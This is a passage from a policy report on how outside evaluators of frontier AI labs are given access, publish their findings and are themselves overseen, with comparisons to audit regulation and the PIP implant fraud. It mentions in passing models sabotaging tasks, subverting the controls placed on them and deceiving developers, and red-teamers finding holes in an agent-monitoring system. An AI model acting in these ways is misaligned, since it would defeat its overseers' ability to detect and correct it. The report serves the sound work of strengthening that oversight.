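| Staff | How the company's procedures work in practice | Whether the people interviewed left something out |

If a public chatbot refuses 1,000 requests for help with making a virus, the refusals don't show whether the model is unable to help or has only been trained to refuse. The difference matters if somebody steals the model and trains the refusals away. An evaluator given a version without safeguards can make the same requests and have a biologist grade the answers.

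Even full access to the finished model may come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks arise while a developer is using a model internally, often long before release. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. Apollo's main example is the July attack on Hugging Face, which happened at a much earlier stage of development than outsiders usually test. Apollo wants to be an embedded evaluator and would benefit from the access it recommends, but its example is hard to rebut, because most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI had not released and no test of the public product could have revealed it.

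Labs can show outsiders their internal models when they want to. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that the models write before they answer. METR (2025) had already interviewed key employees for its review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, which also drew on internal documents and written answers to METR's questions.

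A tight deadline can make good access nearly useless. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that Apollo had a near-final version of OpenAI's Astra for three days and decided that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. A short test can easily miss rare misbehaviour. If a model sabotages one task in 1,000 at random, an evaluator with time for 300 tasks has a 74% chance of seeing no sabotage. With time for 3,000 tasks, the chance falls to 5%. A developer that allows only three days can therefore make a clean result likely without hiding anything.

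### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators "employee-like" access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then made a similar promise. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving such access to METR. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a non-profit that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (a company that analyses models' internal workings).

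| Term | METR at Anthropic | The assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Six people with broad access to internal tools and systems | A separate set of questions, models and records for each assessor |
| Publication | METR publishes its risk assessments, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors write their own reports, but Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction and delay | Anthropic can redact non-public information, and METR can disclose that it did | OpenAI can ask for redactions and for time before publication; Apollo and Transluce can say how redactions affected their conclusions |
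| Ending | No law requires Anthropic to continue | Apollo's pilot lasts four months and Transluce's six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to extend access |

The METR team has nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic also supplies the team's computers and office space. Anthropic can't veto publication of the team's risk analysis, which made headlines abroad, including *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). Anthropic's other evaluators, who include Accenture and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, have less access and more limited rights to publish. A certifying office therefore can't assume that all of Anthropic's evaluators work on METR's terms.

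Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It shows this information to evaluators instead and lets them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. This arrangement is sensible, but readers have to trust the evaluator, sometimes heavily, instead of seeing all the evidence themselves.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the clearest case. METR freely published its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed information that could "accelerate other AI developers". That reason covers a lot, because a report on how fast a lab is improving its models consists largely of things its competitors would like to know. METR added that much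 of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is when readers most need to see the evidence, since another expert might have read it differently.

METR reduced the problem by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but nobody outside the arrangement can repeat the analysis. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said an evaluator's expertise and the repeatability of its tests matter alongside access.

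Decent evidence suggests that METR uses its freedom to criticise. In May, before the embedded arrangement, METR (2026) said publicly that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. It expected Anthropic to revise the report. METR published both its original review and an updated one, and explained how they differed.

Anthropic could still withdraw the access that makes such criticism possible. SE Gyges objects that METR has no authority over Anthropic "that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". The same is true of every voluntary arrangement, including OpenAI's. A lab that expelled its evaluators after a harsh report would look terrible, but it could instead wait a few months and offer them narrower terms.

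### What OpenAI's assessors can do

OpenAI has given each assessor a different job. Apollo's six people will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) divides this into four questions: whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It can examine training records and versions of the model saved during training, and sets its own priorities within the agreed limits.

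Goodfire's work, by contrast, is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a certifying office should not count it as an independent assessment.

The advantage of a narrow job is that an assessor with a precise question and the right records may answer it better than one who searches broadly. Even six people with access to most of a lab cannot read everything in it. But the developer helps choose the question, and the four assessors may never find the worst problem if it lies outside all their scopes.

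The rules on talking to employees make such a discovery less likely. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches its team, unless OpenAI has approved that employee in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This makes it hard for an engineer to quietly raise a worry about a manager's decision. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other employees and that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations.

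Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that the monitoring system was off for a weekend. If Apollo has the logs, it can check the claim and publish it if it is true. If Apollo doesn't have them and OpenAI declines to confirm the claim, Apollo can reveal only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions. The rule fairly protects OpenAI from gossip and faulty memories, but it also means that when OpenAI won't confirm an incident like this, the public learns of it only if the logs are good enough to establish it.

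Transluce acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. From early December, its staff will review selected alignment tests and a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can ask for more, and will report publicly which requests OpenAI declined. But they cannot publish results about internal-only models, the kind that did most of the damage in July. The OpenAI Foundation's board committee on safety will receive the complete findings, but no government office is entitled to them. The committee is a useful internal check, but it belongs to the organisation under assessment.

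Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's voluntary pilots but thinks they fall short of Altman's pledge. That seems right, based on Transluce's own description. The pilots may still lead to something better, and Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with a deeper assessment in early 2027.

OpenAI's principles for safety assessors also include giving the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The case for this is strong when the problem is a security hole. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. Publishing the details before OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities would have shown attackers how to exploit them.

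The same delay can do harm if the developer releases the model in the meantime. With a 60-day delay and a release in the third week, customers would use a model with a known fault for nearly six weeks before hearing about it. A certifying office could accept a fixed delay if the evaluator tells the government about the fault immediately and the delay ends when the model is released. The evaluator could then publish the existence and seriousness of the fault while withholding the technical details.

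### What the FRONTIER Act would guarantee

The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would replace much of this bargaining with legal rights, at least for the IVOs that assess the biggest developers. Under section 5(e), a developer must give its IVO timely access, on request, to the unredacted records, systems and staff the IVO reasonably needs. The developer may set security and confidentiality rules, but must tailor them narrowly. If the developer refuses access, the IVO could refer the matter to the Attorney General, and the developer could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. A developer that just meets the bill's threshold of $10 billion in AI spending over three years spends about $9 million a day, so it could afford to refuse for a while.

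The IVO must also describe in its report any material limit on its scope, access or information. This duty would make it harder for a developer to present three days of testing as a thorough examination. Certifying offices elsewhere could easily adopt the same duty, since it requires no new power over developers.

Section 5(f) requires the IVO to send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, but Transluce's agreement lets OpenAI see the report before publication and ask for cuts. A developer that sees a report first can contest every sentence before anyone else knows what the original version contained. Sharing an earlier draft so that the developer can correct errors is often useful, and the bill does not forbid it. The regulations should require the IVO to keep its drafts and explain any changes, much as METR did voluntarily in May.

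The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Section 5(m) lets the developer redact only what it reasonably must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, privacy or its methods of preventing risk, and it must describe and justify the redactions. Under section 5(j), the Under Secretary, the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general can challenge a redaction as too broad. The Under Secretary then has 30 days to rule on the challenge and may read the unredacted report.

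Many of Anthropic's redactions in the METR report would probably remain after such a review, because information that would speed up a competitor is close to the definition of a trade secret. The public might learn no more than it does now, but the Under Secretary and the Attorney General, who have the power to act, could demand the full report and the material behind it.

The IVO itself cannot ask for a review of the redactions, although it knows what they conceal. If an IVO decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must tell the government and the developer within seven days, but section 5(j) does not require the developer to publish this supplemental report. If the IVO changed its mind just after a regular report, the public could wait about seven months to find out. The bill should require a one-sentence public notice that the finding no longer stands, since this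 would reveal no secrets.

Compliance auditors, who need no licence, would have weaker rights. Section 4(c) gives them access to what they reasonably need, but lets the developer restrict note-taking and copying and bar them from keeping or removing materials. An auditor without notes will struggle to defend its report later. If California's ten-year rule on keeping evidence also applied, the auditor would probably have to persuade the developer to store the evidence on the auditor's behalf.

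### Leaks and national security

Labs have good reason to fear leaks. Someone who steals a frontier model's weights can run it without the developer's monitoring and train away its refusals. Evaluators are small organisations, and attackers have already targeted METR. It disclosed in August 2026 that they had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information either time, but an evaluator that stored a lab's weights or training records would be a much more attractive target.

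The best way to protect a lab's secrets is to keep them at the lab. At both Anthropic and OpenAI, evaluators work on the lab's premises and equipment, so they can run a model without taking a copy away. The labs say little in their announcements about the drawback, which is that a company supplying the computers may be able to see what evaluators search for and learn what they suspect before they have finished. The contract should let the lab's security staff read the logs of these searches but bar the teams under assessment from seeing them.

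What evaluators remember is harder to protect. METR has agreed to assess both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its staff cannot forget how one lab trains its models when they visit the other. Separate teams would help, though an organisation of METR's size may not have enough specialists for two.

National security is a stronger reason for secrecy than competition, because some findings would be dangerous in anyone's hands. If an evaluator gets a model to design a workable cyberweapon, the public should learn that the model can do it but not how. The FRONTIER Act allows this by letting the developer leave a confidential annex out of the public version, while officials can still read the whole report. But a developer or an official could also invoke national security to hide something merely embarrassing. If that were a failure in a model the government uses, the Under Secretary would be a poor judge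 of the redaction.

An evaluator that has read the full text can partly protect against this by publishing its opinion of the redactions. METR (2026) did so after seeing the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. It judged the redactions on four criteria, including their scope and whether METR agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for them. A certifying office could require every evaluator to do the same. The opinion would not reveal the redacted material, and developers would know that an expert was going to comment on their reasons for each redaction.

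### Evaluators and resident bank examiners

Evaluators who spend months in a company's offices may come to see its problems the way its staff do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has defended embedding evaluators by comparing it with banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. US agencies have long stationed examiners in the largest banks, where they read internal reports, attend meetings and question managers throughout the year.

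METR's position looks weak compared with a bank examiner's. A bank cannot send its examiners away, because the law entitles them to see its records, and their agency can fine the bank or order it to change its practices. METR has a desk at the lab but none of these powers, so it can put pressure on the lab mainly by publishing what it finds. Bank examiners hardly use publicity, since their findings are confidential and a bank may not even reveal its rating, but they can manage without it because their agency can act on what they find. An evaluator that can neither issue orders nor publish its evidence depends almost entirely on the lab's goodwill.

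Even examiners with legal powers can miss a lot. Dozens were working at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in its London office lost about $6 billion. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left important data out of its reports to supervisors. A team of six at a frontier lab will also depend on what people choose to show it, no matter how many systems it can access. SE Gyges thinks METR has too few staff for the task.

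Bank supervisors have some defences against examiners becoming too close to the banks they examine. They rotate examiners between banks, and US law bars a senior examiner from taking a job at the bank for a year after leaving the agency. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors also include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. But each member of Transluce's team needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A bank has no such say over who examines it. A certifying office could let labs object to individuals only on security grounds and require labs to give the office their reasons, so that a lab could not quietly exclude someone it found difficult.

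The office could also require that someone who has never worked inside the lab review the evidence before the evaluator signs its report. That reviewer would need to see the unredacted material, so the lab would have to agree to this access before the assessment begins.

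## Checking an evaluator's work after approval

An evaluator can pass a hard entrance test and gain good access to a lab, then do careless work once nobody is grading it. To catch this, a certifying office can read the evaluator's reports, inspect its files, repeat some of its tests, investigate after an accident and listen to its staff. If the office finds bad work, it can suspend or remove the evaluator, and people who were harmed may be able to sue. Regulators of financial audits and medical devices relied on the weaker of these tools for years and added stronger ones after a scandal.

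### Periodic reports

Reading reports takes the least work of any form of supervision, but the reports have to show what the evaluator did. Under SB 813, in the text on GovBuddy, an IVO's annual report doesn't have to include any audits, so the agency could supervise an IVO for years without seeing any of its work.

The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would do better by giving the Under Secretary every assessment report in full. The lead assessor would have to certify that the report is accurate, omits nothing material and comes from a qualified evaluator without conflicts of interest. If five developers counted as very large, the Under Secretary would receive at least ten reports a year, few enough for a small team to read closely and compare. The team might notice that one evaluator never recommends a fix, or that another tested for cyberattacks in spring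 but not in autumn.

Readers can rarely tell from a well-written report that the work behind it was bad. Requiring a signature gives one named person a reason to be careful, but it doesn't guarantee good work, since the accounting firm Arthur Andersen signed off Enron's accounts every year.

### Arthur Andersen and the inspection of audit files

Enron, an energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding large debts in partnerships, some of them run by its finance chief. Its auditor, Andersen, was one of the world's five biggest accounting firms. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. When investigators began looking into Enron, Andersen staff shredded many Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing listed companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned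 the conviction in 2005 because the judge's instructions to the jury had been too loose, but by then almost all of Andersen's 85,000 staff had gone.

Until then, the big accounting firms had reviewed one another every three years. Deloitte passed Andersen in a review that came out weeks after Enron's bankruptcy. A reviewer had little reason to be harsh, since the firm under review might later review it.

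In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, Congress replaced this arrangement for auditors of listed companies with a regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which answers to the SEC. The PCAOB inspects firms with 100 or more listed clients every year, and smaller ones at least once every three years. Ho and Flook (2026) explain in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* that inspectors choose most audits by risk and a few at random. The inspectors read the auditors' working papers, question the team and put their criticisms in writing. The firm can respond to the criticisms, and later has 30 days to contest the draft report.

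The US audit regulator, the PCAOB, publishes its final report on an audit firm but withholds its criticisms of the firm's quality controls. If the firm doesn't fix those problems within 12 months, the PCAOB publishes the criticisms too, as it did for two older reports on 1 September (PCAOB, 2026). This gives the firm a good reason to fix the problems, because that is the only way to keep the criticisms private.

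Inspectors don't repeat the audit. They look for places where the auditor lacked enough evidence to support its opinion when it signed, and the PCAOB counts an audit with a serious gap of this kind as deficient. Ho and Flook give these deficiency rates for the six largest firms:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
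| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

These figures overstate how common deficient audits are, because inspectors pick risky ones. An audit can also be deficient even when the accounts are accurate. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the audit profession's own body, notes that only one of the 312 audits inspected at these firms in 2025 led a company to correct its accounts. This suggests the accounts were mostly sound, but auditors who did deficient work might still have missed a fraud if there had been one.

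Even so, deficient audits remain common after two decades of inspection. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) puts the rate across all inspected firms at 39% in 2024, down from 46% the year before. The rate was higher for brokerage firms, where inspectors found faults in 66% of the audits they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). Internationally, Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that audit regulators find fewer problems than in 2014 but more than in 2022.

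### Better audits or softer inspectors

The four biggest firms' combined rate fell from 20% in 2024 to 8% in 2025. George Kramer, a lawyer who spent 12 years at the PCAOB, questions the drop in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been 14% or 17%, depending on the starting year. He puts the odds that chance alone explains the fall at 1 in 14,000. He also notes that the board dated the four reports over nine weeks, although it had dated all four on the same day the year before. He suspects that some firms persuaded the board, or possibly the SEC, to remove findings from the drafts, but the process is confidential and he admits that this is speculation.

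Some evidence suggests that the audits did improve. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Rates had already started falling under the previous leadership, and BDO's fell by more percentage points than any big firm's. According to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025), the board's acting chair was predicting lower rates in 2025 months before the new board members arrived. Real improvement probably explains much of the fall, but outsiders can't tell how much, because the rate depends on the inspectors' strictness as well as the auditors' work. A certifying office for AI evaluators would have the same problem if it published only a deficiency rate.

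Academic studies are more encouraging about inspection in general. For several years, some foreign governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect local auditors that had clients listed in the United States. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, found that foreign auditors the board could inspect more often warned that a client might not survive, and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls, than those it could not. This is a good comparison because governments, not the auditors, decided who escaped inspection. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, found that investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings news after inspections began, presumably because they trusted the numbers more.

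Inspection also drove firms out of the market. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality*, counted more than 600 small auditors that stopped auditing listed companies between 2001 and 2008. On average, those that left had done worse work than those that stayed. An office for AI evaluators might also drive out the weaker ones, but because the field has only a handful of evaluators, it could also lose a good one that couldn't afford the paperwork.

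The PCAOB has survived an attempt in the House of Representatives to abolish it, but the SEC has replaced all but one of its board members and cut its budget and staff. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026) counts 28 disciplinary actions over audits in 2025 before the chair left in July and five after. In June 2026, the new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, announced plans to overhaul inspections (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). The board is still active and set up five enforcement units in November (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*).

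### Inspecting an AI evaluator's files

An inspector of AI evaluations would want the logs of every test run, including runs the evaluator discarded, as well as the prompts, a sample of transcripts and earlier drafts of the report. With these, the inspector could discover that a finding of "no signs of sabotage" was based on 40 of 4,000 transcripts, or that the evaluator ran a test six times and reported the mildest result.

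The FRONTIER Act would require licensed IVOs to keep each report and its supporting materials for at least five years and show them to the Under Secretary or the Attorney General on request. But no clause requires anyone to request them, so the regulations should set a minimum number of inspections a year.

File inspection is moderately expensive. The PCAOB was spending about $400 million a year before the recent cuts, most of it on inspections, but it supervises hundreds of firms. An office overseeing ten AI assessments a year could inspect four. If each inspection took two specialists three weeks, the four would take 24 person-weeks.

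The evaluator must not know which files the inspectors will choose. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges that included using leaked lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. Its staff had used the lists to improve the files before the inspectors arrived. An office can reduce this risk by choosing the files on the morning of the visit.

An evaluator can keep perfect records of a flawed test. The evaluator that used the wrong indentation on the model Oak would have had complete logs and sensible prompts, but a false result. Somebody has to test the model again to find that error.

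### The breast implants nobody tested

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in its approved design. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world received PIP implants. PIP needed a certificate from a notified body to sell the implants in the EU, and it hired the German testing company TÜV Rheinland.

TÜV examined the design documents and PIP's quality control system. It visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. During those years it never checked PIP's business records or had an implant tested. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors came. France's medical regulator discovered the fraud in March 2010, when it inspected the factory after reports that the implants ruptured unusually often.

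TÜV could probably have caught PIP by comparing the company's invoices with its production figures. PIP bought far too little of the approved gel to fill the implants it was making.

Courts disagreed about whether TÜV should have investigated. In a German patient's case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test products or examine business records. But a body with evidence that a device might not meet the rules had to take all the steps necessary to find out. Germany's highest civil court then rejected the patient's claim, though it decided in another case in 2020 that patients could in principle sue a careless certifier. In France, after years of contradictory rulings, the Paris appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent.

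The EU changed the rules without waiting for the courts to agree. In 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies visit manufacturers without notice at least once every three years, test samples of their products and compare their purchases of critical materials with their output. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 made unannounced visits compulsory, but only once every five years. These visits catch manufacturers that follow the rules only when they expect inspectors, though some journeys are wasted and the factory's work is disrupted for a day. They are less effective against fraud that is hidden in a supplier's books or that stops and starts between visits.

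AI evaluators can adopt the arithmetic checks as well as the visits. If a lab states that it monitors all internal use of a model, the evaluator can compare the number of requests its computers processed with the number its monitoring system recorded. If the computers handled 50 million requests and the system recorded 40 million, the lab did not monitor the other 10 million. This comparison takes an afternoon if the lab hands over both sets of records, and the evaluator doesn't need to understand how the model works.

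An evaluator can also test the product that customers receive, which TÜV did not do. A developer could submit a cautious version of a model for assessment and release a different one, deliberately or because an engineer changed a setting. The evaluator could open an ordinary customer account under another name, repeat a few hundred questions from the assessment and compare the answers. Developers often ban such accounts in their terms of use, so the contract or the law would have to permit them.

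### Repeating part of the work

A back-check is the strongest test of an evaluator's result because a second evaluator examines the model itself, not only the first evaluator's report. Gujarat's pollution regulator used back-checks as part of a reform that led its auditors to report more truthfully.

Section 5(h) of the FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order an "ad hoc" assessment at any time, for one of three purposes: to reproduce or validate earlier findings, to check whether a developer has made the recommended fixes, or to monitor a significant change in risk, for example after a serious incident. The Under Secretary could order the developer to obtain the assessment or order a licensed IVO to produce a report.

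This is a valuable power, but the clause doesn't require a different IVO to do the work. An official could ask an evaluator to validate its own findings, which would be a nearly worthless check. Or the developer could choose the second evaluator, which would then have the usual reason to please its client. The regulations should require the Under Secretary to pick an IVO with no connection to the first report. The bill also doesn't specify who pays for an assessment that the Under Secretary orders directly from an IVO.

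A developer may update an AI model between the first evaluation and the back-check, which makes the results hard to compare. Pollution inspectors face the same problem when a chimney smokes less on the day of the second visit. The bill's five-year rule covers reports and supporting materials but doesn't clearly cover the model itself. Unless the developer keeps the exact version that the first evaluator tested, with the same tools and settings, any difference between the results could come from those changes rather than from a fault in the first evaluator's work.

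The two evaluators also have to run enough tests. Suppose the first reports that a model broke into a network in 10 of 50 attempts, and the second reports six of 50. Luck could easily explain that difference. If the results were 200 and 120 out of 1,000, luck would be a very unlikely explanation, and the office should ask both evaluators how they prompted the model.

### How many back-checks deter leniency

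An office can't repeat every assessment, but it can repeat enough of them to make leniency a bad bet. Leniency doesn't pay when

chance of a back-check × chance that it finds the fault × penalty > gain from being lenient.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an evaluator gains $2 million by overlooking a fault, because the grateful client renews its contract. A back-check finds the fault half the time, and the penalty is $20 million. Each back-check then costs a lenient evaluator $10 million on average. The office must therefore back-check at least one assessment in five, the rate at which the expected penalty equals the gain. The answer changes a lot with the assumptions:

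| Situation | Chance of finding the fault | Penalty | Share of assessments to back-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 50% | $20 million | 20% |
| Capability test that is easy to repeat | 80% | $20 million | 12.5% |
| Adequacy assessment that rests on judgement | 20% | $20 million | 50% |
| Small evaluator that can pay only $5 million | 50% | $5 million | 80% |
| Evaluator that loses only a $2 million fee | 50% | $2 million | Impossible |

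In the last row, even a back-check of every assessment would cost the evaluator only $1 million on average, so it would still gain more than it lost. Penalties in financial auditing were once almost this weak. In June 2001, six months before Enron collapsed, the SEC fined Enron's auditor, Andersen, $7 million over its audits of Waste Management, a rubbish company that had overstated its profits by more than $1 billion. The fine was a record for a large accounting firm, but Andersen's yearly revenue was about $9 billion.

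If one in five assessments is back-checked, ten assessments a year would require two back-checks. If an assessment costs $2 million and a back-check repeats a quarter of the work, the back-checks would cost $1 million a year, a small fraction of what the labs spend. The office should pick the assessments at random and announce its choice only after the first evaluator has signed.

The formula assumes that an evaluator weighs the risk of a penalty, but many bad assessments come from honest mistakes that no penalty would deter. It also assumes that the office can prove a fault. If two competent evaluators disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, fining the more optimistic one would encourage the others to be pessimistic. Heavy penalties make sense for concealed results and skipped tests, but they are much harder to justify for differences of opinion.

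### Reviews after an incident

An accident can reveal a fault that every earlier check missed. The office can then reopen the evaluator's file and ask whether the evaluator had the information it needed to foresee the problem. Brundage and colleagues want serious incidents to trigger a new review automatically, in addition to scheduled reviews.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would generally have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, a loss of control, or a model deceiving its developer outside a test in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The Under Secretary could respond with an ad hoc assessment, but the bill doesn't require anyone to compare the incident with the evaluator's last report. The Under Secretary would also anonymize and aggregate incidents in the yearly report to Congress, so outsiders could not tell which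 evaluators' clients have repeated incidents.

Incident reviews come too late for the victims, miss any fault that hasn't yet caused an incident, and can occupy scarce experts for months. They are also prone to hindsight bias, because warning signs look obvious to people who know what happened next. To guard against this, the office could ask two or three other evaluators who haven't heard about the incident to assess the original file. If they would also have passed the developer, the standard is probably more at fault than the original evaluator.

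### Complaints from staff

Some misconduct is never written down. If a manager tells a tester to stop looking, only the people in the room may know. Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to several of Enron's methods. Andersen took him off Enron matters in early 2001 after Enron complained about him. A regulator that heard from Bass then would have learned more than it could from Andersen's signed reports.

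The FRONTIER Act would create a confidential channel for the public to report critical safety incidents. If a tester saw a colleague delete a bad result, that would not count as such an incident. The Under Secretary would have to review incident reports from developers, but could choose whether to review those from the public. The bill also would not protect people who speak up from losing their jobs.

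A complaints channel costs little to run, though somebody has to separate serious complaints from grudges. Its main weakness in this field is that anonymity is hard to protect. When six people work on an assessment, their employer can often guess who complained. A better law would let evaluators' staff report any breach of the rules, ban retaliation and allow the office to follow up a complaint under cover of a routine file inspection. Even then, complaints won't reveal a mistake the whole team shares.

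### Suspending an evaluator or revoking its licence

SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act both list reasons for removing an evaluator, and the lists differ in interesting ways.

| Reason | SB 813 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading information | In the application, audit reports or disclosures | In the evaluator's plan; knowing falsehoods in reports also breach the Act |
| Departing from agreed methods | Failing to follow "appropriate standards" | Departing from its own plan in a way that materially impairs its work |
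| Lost independence | Conflicts of interest that impair it | A material change that compromises independence from the AI industry |
| Poor records | Yes | Yes, as a breach of the Act's record-keeping duty |
| Doubts about integrity, objectivity or competence | Yes | Not listed |
| Lapses in cybersecurity | Yes | Not listed |
| A verified model turns out to be inadequately safe | Not listed | Yes, unless the evaluator had recommended an adequate fix and the developer hadn't made it |

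California's list is better for catching problems early. The agency could act against an evaluator for leaving its passwords exposed or hiring an incompetent team, even if no model had yet caused harm. SB 813 provides for suspension as well as termination. But the agency only has to write procedures that take the listed reasons into account, and an evaluator that loses its designation can keep auditing while it remains registered.

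The federal list has more force, since the Under Secretary must revoke the licence after making any of the listed findings, and an unlicensed evaluator can't do the work. Obsolete methods are also a ground for revocation. But parts of the list are too strict to use. One ground is that the IVO "has failed to comply with its obligations under section 5", and the failure need not be serious. Section 5 gives an IVO seven days to send certain reports. Read literally, the bill would require the Under Secretary to revoke the licence of an evaluator that took eight. No sensible official would do that, so officials would learn to avoid making formal findings, even when one was deserved.

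The bill also provides few milder punishments. Its fines for breaches of section 5 apply to developers, not IVOs. The regulations must cover circumstances that call for "corrective action or loss of license", so the Under Secretary could probably create intermediate steps, and should. An evaluator with a weak biology team could lose permission to assess biological risks but keep the rest of its licence. One with poor records could be barred from taking new clients but allowed to finish its current work under supervision.

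The fall of Andersen is the best argument for having such steps. More than 2,000 listed companies had to find a new auditor, many employees who had never worked on Enron lost their jobs, and the five big firms became four. Three years later, prosecutors had strong evidence that KPMG had sold illegal tax shelters, but they settled for $456 million and a promise of good behaviour instead of putting the firm on trial. Many observers thought the government feared being left with three firms. If there are only two or three IVOs, each will know that the Under Secretary has the same reason to avoid losing one.

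### Removing an evaluator when a model fails

The rule on failed models is the most unusual part of the federal list. Fathom, the sponsor of California's bill, praises the FRONTIER Act for making verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes", not just for following a procedure. This is attractive because TÜV Rheinland followed a procedure and women still received implants containing industrial silicone. The rule also rewards evaluators for putting warnings in writing.

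However, catastrophes are too rare for the rule to reliably tell good evaluators from bad ones. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each developer with a good evaluator has a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe each year, and each developer with a bad evaluator has a 2% chance. Each evaluator has three clients. After ten years, which is several generations of AI models, about 14% of the good evaluators will have had a client with a catastrophe, compared with about 45% of the bad ones. The rule would have left more than half of the bad evaluators in business and put some of the good ones at risk, depending on what they had written in their reports.

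The bill's wording partly solves this problem. The Under Secretary has to find that a model failed to reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which could happen without a catastrophe. For example, a back-check might show that a safeguard never worked, or a thief might copy a model's weights and do nothing with them. Such failures are much more common than disasters, so they would allow a fairer comparison between evaluators. But the bill doesn't define what it means for an IVO to have "verified" a model, and the assessments cover a developer's framework and safeguards as a whole. An evaluator facing revocation would therefore argue that it hadn't verified any particular model.

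The office should treat a model's failure as a reason to investigate the evaluator, and base any punishment on what it finds in the file. It should revoke the licence of an evaluator that skipped the relevant test, even if the model never hurt anyone, but not of one that did careful work and was unlucky.

### Lawsuits and the immunity for licensed evaluators

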